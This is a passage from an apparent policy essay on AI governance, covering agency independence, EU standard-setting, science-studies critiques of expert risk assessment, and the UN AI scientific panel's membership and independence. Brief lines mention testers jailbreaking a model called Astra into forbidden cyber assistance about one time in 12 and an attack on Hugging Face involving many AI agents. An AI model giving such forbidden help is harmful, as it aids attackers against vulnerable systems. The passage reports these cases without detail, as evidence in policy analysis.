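The ruling also weakens one of the main reasons to delegate, which is to keep policy stable. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy to change more sharply from one president to the next. A developer might build safeguards to satisfy one administration and find that the next wants different ones.

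### What independence is still possible

On the same day, the Supreme Court protected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents. She was the first governor any president had tried to fire, according to *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* explains that the Court voted five to four to let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office while her case continued. A president who wants to dismiss a governor must have a reason that shows unfitness for the job, and must give the governor the evidence and a chance to respond. The Court justified this exception for the Fed by pointing to the country's first two national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816. Congress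 had kept them out of the president's control because politicians with power over money might abuse it.

An AI regulator has no such predecessor. Its supporters could argue that the same principle applies, since a president might abuse power over AI or interest rates for short-term gain. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy, but she was on the losing side in *Slaughter*.

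Congress could still create an independent body that only investigates and reports. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create agencies to help with its own work, provided they don't exercise executive power. An AI testing office that reported to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, might therefore be beyond the president's control. It could publish an alarming evaluation but could not stop a release. OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI hardly more power than this and leave it in the Commerce Department, where the president can control it.

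Thomas sees the ruling as a reason to prefer a self-regulatory organisation. Its private board would serve terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove its members. But courts let private bodies make binding rules only under government supervision, so an agency under the president's control would have to approve every rule. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The board could refuse to write a rule the president wanted, but he could get the agency to reject any rule he disliked. In Thomas's design, he could also get the agency to write its own rule if the board's response was inadequate.

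The states are a firmer source of independence because the president cannot dismiss their officials. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose head answers to an elected governor. California's law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. A state could go further by requiring a yearly audit, as OpenAI's blueprint proposes nationally, and setting its own rules for who qualifies as an auditor. The auditors would not depend on the White House, and if the state chose them, they would not depend on the company's goodwill either.

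Federal law could end this. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a national framework is in place. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would create a single national standard for audits and for reports on catastrophic risk. One standard would be simpler for companies and cover people in every state. But if Congress also gave all enforcement to a federal agency, the president could dismiss the only remaining regulator, which he can't do with state regulators.

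### Who writes Europe's standards

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the European Union, is part of the European Commission. No single elected president has power over EU regulators. National governments nominate the commissioners, and the elected European Parliament approves them as a group. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it can't dismiss an individual commissioner or the head of the AI Office. This protects officials from sudden political pressure but also makes them remote from voters. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules for general-purpose models and order it to withdraw a model. These powers are stronger than those OpenAI would give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

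Private standards bodies write much of the practical detail of the rules for "high-risk" AI, such as programs that screen job applicants. The AI Act requires suitable accuracy, human oversight and checks for bias, but mostly in general terms. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European associations of national standards bodies, to write technical standards that fill in the details. Both are better known for standards on products such as lifts and electrical plugs. A company may comply in another way, but if it follows a standard that the Commission has formally accepted, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

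Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 13% of qualified women. The EU AI Act does not specify whether that gap is acceptable. A technical standard could set a limit, or require the developer to choose one and write down the reasons. Either would be a decision about fairness, even if it appeared in a document about data quality. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would happen in standardisation, where the European Parliament has no binding veto and few participants know much about fundamental rights.

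*Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. A headcount is only a rough guide to influence, since national delegations cast the formal votes and engineers from industry often know the most about how systems fail. But taking part requires years of mostly unpaid meetings, which small charities, unlike large companies, cannot afford. The EU funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers and others, and they can comment on drafts but not vote.

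Elected politicians have some ways to intervene. Parliament or a member state can object to a standard, but the Commission decides whether to uphold the objection. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate, which would at least move the decision to a public body. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to a group of toy-safety standards, because such standards form part of EU law. People who want to challenge a standard for AI now have a much better claim to read it without paying, but they have no guarantee that independent members will outnumber industry members on the committee that writes it, which Thomas would require of an American board.

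## What science and technology studies objects to in expert risk governance

Adding independent members to a standards committee would change who answers its questions about AI, but not who chose them. Science and technology studies (STS), which studies how scientists produce knowledge and how that knowledge gains authority, deals with both problems. Its scholars make four main objections to leaving risk to experts. They argue that experts miss what local people know, mistake distrust for ignorance, and measure risks without examining how the problem was framed, and that scientists who govern their own field decide who is outside it. The evidence is better for some of these objections than for others.

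### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several upland areas, including parts of Cumbria in north-west England, and said the ban would last three weeks.

The forecast was reasonable for lambs that took in no more caesium. Lambs lose about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). At that rate, a lamb with almost 3,400 becquerels per kilogram would fall below the official limit of 1,000 in three weeks, and the Cumbrian lamb officials tested in May had 1,500. But the scientists assumed that the caesium would bind to the soil and stay out of new grass, as it does in lowland clay. The hills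 are mostly acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up and the lambs ate it again. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions ended in 2012, after 26 years.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the British sociologist Brian Wynne drew on interviews with Cumbrian farmers to describe other mistakes, which the farmers could have prevented. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the contamination fell. But hill farms have so little valley grass that one farmer said the flock would have turned it into "a desert in days". Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral spread on the ground, would bind the caesium, by fencing sheep into plots treated with different amounts. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The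 scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

This is good evidence that experts can miss practical knowledge. But the farmers knew about sheep and grass rather than the chemistry of caesium, so they did not correct the most famous error, the three-week forecast. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government, whose advisory system favoured physical scientists. A wider range of scientists might have corrected the forecast, but correcting the grazing advice required someone who knew hill farming.

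Formal consultation did not prevent these mistakes. In Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary proceedings, the government claimed that it had designed its scheme for marking and releasing sheep "in full consultation with farmers' unions". That may well be true, but officials can negotiate compensation with a union without asking farmers about practical matters such as fencing. Something similar seems to have happened during the 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. An interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* described officials searching Cumbria by helicopter for half a million sheep that two-year-old figures had led them to expect.

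### Distrust and the deficit model

The deficit model attributes public disagreement with experts to a lack of knowledge, which implies that more information will resolve it. Wynne thought the model was wrong about the Cumbrian farmers. Many of them suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex, and not from Chernobyl. Scientists said the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137 in the samples matched Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so the ratio was about one to two in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about one to ten in Sellafield's older material.

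When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about a fire at the Sellafield site in 1957. The researchers at first thought this didn't answer the question, then realised that it did, because the authorities had been secretive about the fire and the farmers saw no reason to believe them now. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had good reason to distrust the scientists' certainty, even if some of their own theories, such as one about steam from Sellafield's cooling towers, had less evidence to support them.

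If the deficit model were right, people who knew more would be much more favourable to new technology. In *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (2008), Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found only a small positive correlation between knowledge of science and favourable attitudes to it. Most of the university experts in Pew's survey distrusted companies to handle AI responsibly, despite being well informed about it. The model has some support, since participants in Meta's 2023 forum became somewhat more positive about AI after a weekend of learning and discussion, but it's a poor general explanation of attitudes to technology. People who fear AI can also misuse the model, by assuming that anyone who stays calm has not understood the danger.

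### How framing changes a measurement

In *Technologies of Humility*, Sheila Jasanoff (2003) calls methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis "technologies of hubris". In her view, they favour risks that are short-term and easy to define, and they hide value judgements behind a claim of objectivity. She argues that experts who use them also rarely learn anything that contradicts the methods' assumptions. For example, chemical testing usually assumes that people are exposed to one chemical at a time, and more precise tests of each chemical would not reveal what several do together. Similarly, after a chemical plant of American design killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry improved its accounting and communication but developed no new way to assess the risk of moving a technology to a very different country.

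AI developers could make the same mistake as the chemical testers if they evaluated each model alone. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents.

The end of the sheep ban shows how much a frame can matter. For decades regulators asked whether a lamb contained more than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. Around 2010 the Food Standards Agency asked instead how much radiation people who ate a lot of this lamb would receive. The dose was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, well under the usual reference level of 1, so a lamb over the old limit could still pose very little danger by the new measure.

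This supports Jasanoff's point about framing, but experts changed the frame, following international guidance from 2007 and 2009. Nisbet, a radiation-protection scientist, reports that the process in which farmers took part had favoured keeping the monitoring scheme for the first 20 years. A few Welsh farmers worried that ending it would damage their lamb's reputation. Wider participation can expose a bad frame, but does not always.

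### Who was outside Asilomar

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments estimated to be riskier, and the US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on their recommendations.

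The organisers of the Asilomar conference had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that Asilomar was a bad model for governing gene editing, because scientists there had reduced a question about the uses of genetic engineering to one about laboratory safety. Asilomar's defenders can reply that the scientists halted their own work before anyone was hurt, and that a wider agenda might have prevented any agreement.

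A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, partly tested whether excluding the public mattered. In 1976 the city held up some recombinant DNA research at its universities and asked a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to review it. After months of hearings, the board let the work proceed with a few safeguards beyond the federal ones. Laypeople could evidently follow the technical arguments, so their ignorance was a weak reason to exclude them. But they came to much the same view of laboratory safety as the scientists, so the exclusion probably mattered more for the subjects that Asilomar had left out, such as editing the genes of human embryos. Governments still had no settled answer on whether to allow that in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes.

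AI researchers have followed the example. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same centre, where participants drew up 23 principles for AI.

### Collins and Evans ask where participation should stop

The strongest reply to these arguments came from within STS. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) accepted that expertise extends beyond people with scientific qualifications. But they thought STS scholars had challenged the boundary between experts and the public so successfully that the field no longer had a way to explain why anyone's advice deserved extra weight. They called this the "problem of extension", and feared that without a clear limit on who has a right to contribute to technical decisions, the result could be paralysis.

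Their solution was to treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience. Contributory expertise is knowing enough to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise is knowing enough to discuss it intelligently with those who do, as a sociologist might after years among physicists. On this account the Cumbrian farmers were uncertified experts on hill sheep rather than laypeople with opinions about science, and the scientists needed enough interactional expertise to learn from them. If the scientists would not acquire it, an intermediary such as a Greenpeace scientist, or Wynne himself, could have spoken for the farmers.

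Collins and Evans's theory excludes people from technical discussions as well as including them, and it gives scientists no special standing outside their own specialisms. A technical discussion of Astra's dangers would include a hospital's network administrator, who knows what fails when the systems go down, but not a Nobel laureate in physics. The physicist would keep the political rights of any other citizen, which Collins and Evans wanted to separate from the technical judgement.

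Jasanoff replied in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that people take part to supply expertise, but also need to challenge the questions that experts have agreed to answer. Wynne objected in *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003) that Collins and Evans took the meaning of a public issue as given and asked only who could help to resolve it. In Cumbria, their approach would have produced better advice on grazing. But the farmers also wanted to know why nobody could show them measurements taken on the hills before Chernobyl, even though the fire at Sellafield had happened nearly 30 years earlier. Their complaint was about which questions the authorities had chosen to ask. Jasanoff and Simmet argue in *No funeral bells* (2017) that societies produce public facts and norms together. If so, it may be impossible to finish the technical part of a decision before starting the political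 part.

These answers are persuasive about who should set the question, but they do not solve the problem of extension. Once people have agreed to ask whether a model's sandbox is secure, somebody has to decide whose answer to trust, and a right to challenge the question does not help them decide. Still, Collins and Evans conceded that secretive experts were a more pressing practical problem than unlimited participation. That is still true of frontier AI, since companies make most of the decisions themselves.

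### Four questions for the Astra evaluation

Jasanoff would keep risk assessment and add "technologies of humility", habits and methods for dealing with what experts cannot predict or control. They concern framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, which she turns into four questions: what is the purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can we know? OpenAI's evaluation of Astra's cyber capabilities answers these questions only in part.

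OpenAI framed its assessment around what a finished model could do and whether its safeguards were good enough for release. By then it was too late to consider whether anyone should build such a model.

Vulnerability depends on more than the size of an attack. Six hundred attacks on small clinics, at $2 million each, would do $1.2 billion of damage without any of them reaching OpenAI's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. The people who run clinics with no backups and one part-time technician could have pointed out that they would suffer much more from the same attack than a bank would.

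It is just as hard to tell from the results who would be harmed. Testers tricked Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance in about one in 12 attempts, but that figure doesn't show whose systems a successful attacker would choose or whether those people would benefit from Astra.

For Jasanoff, learning includes arguing about what went wrong, because a failure can look different to those in charge and those on the margins. The Medicare breach, for example, looked like a technical matter to specialists but far more serious to politicians. Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, studied a similar problem in *Machine Learning, Social Learning and the Governance of Self-Driving Cars* (2018). After a driver died in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, Stilgoe argued that the public and regulators, and not only the company's software, had to learn from mistakes. This is difficult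 when a company controls the data.

Stilgoe has since applied the argument to AI in general. *We Need a Weizenbaum Test for AI* (2023) proposes a test, named after the computer scientist and critic Joseph Weizenbaum, that would judge AI by its value to the public instead of by how well it imitates people. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem. Citizens' Assemblies Can Help* (2024), he recommends assemblies as a partial remedy. Assemblies would suit Jasanoff's questions about purpose and benefit well, provided the sponsor did not fix the question in advance.

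A developer could answer all four questions in its safety report with little effort, but it would still have to decide what to do if the answers conflicted. Jasanoff gives no rule for this, and she acknowledged that her four points might be too weak to change institutions.

### Definitions in the UN panel's report

In July 2026 two writers accused the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, of making political choices in the name of neutrality. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traced how official definitions of AI had gradually dropped references to the people who make it.

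| Definition | Where objectives come from | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | Part of the design |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | A property of the system |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Part of the design |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | A property of the system |

The UN panel's preliminary report describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio worries that policies based on this wording will overlook developers' responsibility. The risk is real, because governments copy each other's definitions, but he may overestimate it. As he acknowledges, the same report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The EU's definition of AI does not say who sets a system's objectives either, yet the AI Act separately defines the companies that supply and use AI and imposes duties on them.

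McNeil (2026) gives a stronger example of framing in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. The panel warns that a few firms in a few countries control the most important resources for AI, but it also promotes rapid adoption worldwide. McNeil points out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. He argues that the UN treats the spread of AI as inevitable, so the problem becomes how to include more countries. Such an analysis would offer little help to a government that wanted to adopt less AI or adopt it later. Many poorer countries do want access, and governments gave the panel its mandate, so the scientists did not choose this frame alone. But calling that mandate "strictly scientific, non-political", as the UN does, makes the choice of frame harder to challenge.

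### Dangers that do not depend on the frame

A defender of expert evaluation can reply that some dangers are measurable however one frames the problem. The best example is weapons uplift, the extra help a model gives someone trying to make a weapon. In a trial OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

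GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result can't be used to judge how dangerous current models are, but the method is a good answer to anyone who thinks risk is only a matter of perspective. A trade unionist and a general could disagree about almost everything else in AI policy and still accept the result of a well-run trial. If the trial showed that a model let ten times as many people start an epidemic, hardly anyone would find that acceptable, whatever their values.

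People would still have to choose what to test. OpenAI's participants answered questions rather than working in a laboratory, where an attacker might fail for practical reasons that written answers don't reveal. People would also have to decide how large an increase should stop a release. Jasanoff's criticism applies to these choices, not to the arithmetic. It also applies to the choice to study weapons rather than other dangers, since a company can test uplift in a few weeks, while a model's effect on small clinics might take years to measure.

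## Who counts as an expert on scientific panels about AI

Scientific panels on AI choose which dangers to study on behalf of governments. They read the existing research, judge how strong it is, and report what scientists know and where they disagree. They do not make rules, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not recommend policies either, according to the UN's *FAQ*. It presents its reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do. It matters who writes these reports because diplomats who receive a long chapter on cyberattacks and a paragraph on underpaid data workers will probably spend most of their time on cyberattacks.

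Governments limited the UN panel's mandate to non-military AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons, even if its members consider them dangerous. Within that limit, the panel's 40 members chose their own themes, and a different 40 people might have chosen others. In the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, explained that the whole panel picked seven themes, including economics, security and human rights. Members then ranked the working groups they wanted to join.

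### How the UN chose 40 people

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025. The selection then had four steps:

1. Between 25 September and 31 October 2025, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied.
2. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. They were the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes. Governments' nominations received "due consideration", and no nationality could have more than two members.
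3. On 4 February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, about one applicant in 65.
4. On 12 February the General Assembly appointed all 40 for three years, by 117 votes to 2.

The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN (2026), the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (Desmarais) reports that she also said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This objection is weak against the panel itself, which can't dictate anything, but stronger as a prediction of what may follow. A shared account of the dangers is often the first step towards common rules, and the bloc of developing countries told the Assembly that it wanted comprehensive international frameworks.

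Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions and his management post at a state-owned bank. The only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39.

Governments had already argued about how much say they should have in the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts and to have a loose link through which to guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In the end, governments could nominate candidates and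 had to approve the list, but UN officials narrowed the field from 2,600 applicants to 40. The vote gives the panel some input legitimacy, but it does not show why one applicant was a better choice than another.

### Who the members are

The UN's *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each member but does not classify them by discipline, region or type of employer, so the counts below follow a few rules. Each member's field is the one the biography stresses, and a computer scientist who studies AI's social effects counts under computing. Region is the UN voting group of the member's listed country, with Türkiye and Israel in the Western group. Employer is the first one named, except for Neznamov, who counts under companies because of his post at a bank.

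| Classified by | Members |
|---|---|
| Field | Computing, AI and data science 32; physics 2; one each in philosophy, economics, medicine, journalism, AI governance, and children's rights online |
| Region | Western Europe and other Western countries 15; Asia-Pacific 10; Africa 8; Latin America and the Caribbean 4; Eastern Europe 3 |
| Employer | Universities 26; companies 7; public research bodies 3; a health non-profit 1; a news organisation 1; not stated 2 |

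The panel is more diverse by nationality than by discipline. Computer scientists hold 32 of the 40 seats, although at least seven of them work on responsible AI or AI's effects on society. No member's biography mentions work for a trade union. A panel can make up for some gaps by reading widely, and this one drew on labour research by the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, but it still needs members who can judge that research. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that she had learned a lot from the panel's Singaporean economist, according to a UN transcript. He is the only economist on the panel, so few colleagues were in a position to correct him.

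Nationality is also a weaker guide to members' experience than it seems. Four of the eight African members hold university posts in Europe or North America, though one of them also co-founded an AI research centre in Burkina Faso. At least eight members have posts in the United States, counting Ressa's professorship at Columbia, but only two of them sit on the panel as Americans.

Four of the company employees work for large American technology firms: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke questions whether governments can shield the panel from such firms when the firms' staff are on it. Classifying members by employer also misses some commercial interests, since at least three of the university members have helped found businesses in the field.

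### The dispute over independence

The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, warning chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published a critique titled *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but objected that outsiders had no way to check.

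The first gap concerns members' conflicts of interest. The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. At the June briefing, the EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts when so many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. In her closing remarks, Ressa named four protections: a balanced membership, members who serve as individuals, collective drafting, and continued contact with every region. These help, but none determines when members should recuse themselves, such as when the panel assesses a Google model and one member works for Google DeepMind.

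The panel's funding is just as hard to assess. Under the resolution that created it, the Secretary-General had to find support "within existing resources", at a time when the UN was short of cash. In June Bengio asked governments for money to hold more meetings in person. The preliminary report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from technology wealth, but does not give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work. This would protect the panel's work, because a donor that can withdraw support from a single study has some power over its findings.

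On 25 September, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) made a more serious charge in the Byline Times, a British newspaper. His article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed, and the headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged only "conflicts" of interest, which is not an admission that donors influenced the findings. The panel does not appear to have replied publicly.

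A researcher who owns shares in an AI company has a much stronger conflict of interest than one whose institute once took a grant from a foundation that also backed the company. If the UN published the declarations of interest it already requires, readers could tell these cases apart without relying on the newspaper or the panel.

### What happens to disagreement

Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel "smoothed" its disagreements into a broad consensus and added only a general note that no member endorses every point. Ressa had told governments that any member could refuse to support a particular wording and that such dissent "stays visible". It may be visible to the panel's members, who could all read each other's drafts and attend each other's meetings, but that does not help a minister who reads the finished text.

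Suppose 38 members of a 40-person panel think that AI agents could soon cause a major accident and two do not. The drafters soften their sentence about this risk until all 40 accept it. They might have written the same sentence after a 20 to 20 split, even though the minister would prepare differently in the two cases.

Ressa describes the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", which is fair for the warnings, since a text that everyone accepts leaves out the most alarming claims. But it also leaves out the most hopeful claims about medicine or farming, so readers can't infer that the members' average view of AI is darker than the text.

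The panel had little time to do better. Most of its members did not know each other when the Assembly appointed them in February, and Ressa says they wrote the text in about a month and a half. The next annual report, due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, will be a better test of how the panel handles disagreement.

### Whose evidence gets in

The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. For example, flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* claims that the panel's account of Anthropic's model Mythos cites two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's security programme.

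The panel had few alternatives. Its task is to summarise existing research, and for the newest models much of that research comes from the companies that build them. Ressa told reporters that developers are the ones who can see how the systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what those developers choose to share.

A panel's dependence on AI companies for evidence may also affect which risks get attention. Company tests are quick, whereas Bengio says studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two. A panel that wants current evidence will therefore have much more on capabilities than on employment, even if no member has a conflict of interest. The panel could at least mark each claim that only a developer has checked.

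### Three designs, and the climate panel

Two other expert groups do similar work under different rules. The International AI Safety Report began at the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
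|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | UN bodies screen applicants, the Secretary-General proposes names and the General Assembly appoints them | Britain picked the chair; 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers | The European Commission, after an open call |
| Who approves the text | The panel | The chair and the writers | The panel, though the Commission decides what to do with its advice |
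| How readers learn of dissent | A general note that no member endorses every point | The text describes competing views | The AI Act does not specify |
| How it handles conflicts | Members must disclose interests, but the UN had not published the declarations by July 2026 | It names its writers and outside reviewers, some of them from AI companies | Members must be independent of AI providers and make public declarations of interests |

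The International AI Safety Report handles dissent best, because it shows a minister that the experts are divided and roughly how. Its 2025 edition says that some experts think people losing control of AI is implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The International AI Safety Report's weakness is that it gives a lot of influence to its chair, Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel. Ressa told governments that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's risks. The panel can properly cite a large review, but a government that treats the panel's findings as independent confirmation of the report's will count some of the same judgements twice.

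The EU has the strictest rule on conflicts of interest, which would exclude the UN panel members affiliated with Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The EU panel also has more power, because it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a particular model poses a risk across the EU, which the Commission can then investigate. A strict rule makes more sense for a panel that can prompt an investigation into a company than for one that only summarises research.

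The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role than any of these three. Scientists write its long assessments, but government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full assessment, though they can't stop governments from leaving things out. When delegates approved a summary on cutting emissions in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income. Those figures appear only in the full volume, which far fewer politicians read.

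Bengio cited this kind of wrangling as a reason to keep science and policy apart, telling reporters that "the truth gets distorted" when facts and preferences mix. The UN's rules support that separation, since the panel's findings don't need UN approval. This partly answers Tucker and colleagues' question about whether governments could filter the text.

Line-by-line approval makes a summary hard for governments to dismiss later, because they have accepted every sentence of it. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against the UN panel and has not approved any of its text. The IPCC also takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of assessments, and an AI assessment that took that long would describe models that were no longer in use.

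The UN panel could copy other IPCC practices without the delay. IPCC authors use defined terms for uncertainty, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A standing committee reviews their confidential disclosures of interests. The document that created the UN panel did not settle how the panel should make its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations says this happened because governments could not agree and adopted a vague text instead. In February, Britain asked the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement.

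### The argument over fields

Better procedures would not settle which fields should be represented on the panel. Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel's preliminary report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, observed that companies claimed to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They argued that purely technical research could not make AI safe, because the danger also depends on the people and institutions that use it. For example, engineers might train a medical chatbot to give fewer wrong answers, but someone also has to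 study whether tired nurses stop checking its answers. Lazar and Nelson concluded that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count. Adding sociologists to a panel would therefore meet only part of their objection.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced the field to overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk. They studied four ways these communities produce knowledge and recruit people: online forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and prize competitions. People who entered the field this way then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. Three AI safety experts on a panel may therefore come from three institutions but have learned from the same forums and had the same funders. If so, their agreement would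 be weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

The origins of AI safety as a field don't show that its claims are false. Most new fields begin with a small group who share funders and assumptions, and AI ethics has its own conferences and foundations. Only two of the UN panel members' biographies mention AI safety or alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, which doesn't suggest that the field took over the panel. If the field influenced the panel's text, it probably did so through Bengio and the International AI Safety Report rather than through the number of its researchers on the panel, and the other members still had to accept the text.

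The members also differ in how they talk about AI. At an event in New York in September, several of them criticised apocalyptic language about it, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", a view that also suits her employer. Bengio wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

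Some critics think the panel is too gentle with the industry. The Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, accused it of documenting the concentration of wealth in AI and then retreating into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies". Part of this complaint is about the panel's mandate, but a panel still chooses which remedies to describe, and economists who study monopolies might have described stronger ones.

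### Do frontier risks need frontier builders?

Defenders of a more technical panel can reply that some risks are hard to judge for people who haven't built the systems that pose them. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows what goes wrong partway through training, which safeguards engineers found easy to break, and how a test can make a model look safer than it is. Little of this appears in journals. By this standard, the UN panel has too few insiders, since nobody on it works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the biographies of the members from Google DeepMind and Meta don't mention training frontier models.

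This is a good argument for including model builders when the question is what a model can do. It is much weaker for questions about hospitals or labour markets, which on Collins and Evans's account are outside their expertise. The people with the most recent experience also tend to have a financial stake in the answer.

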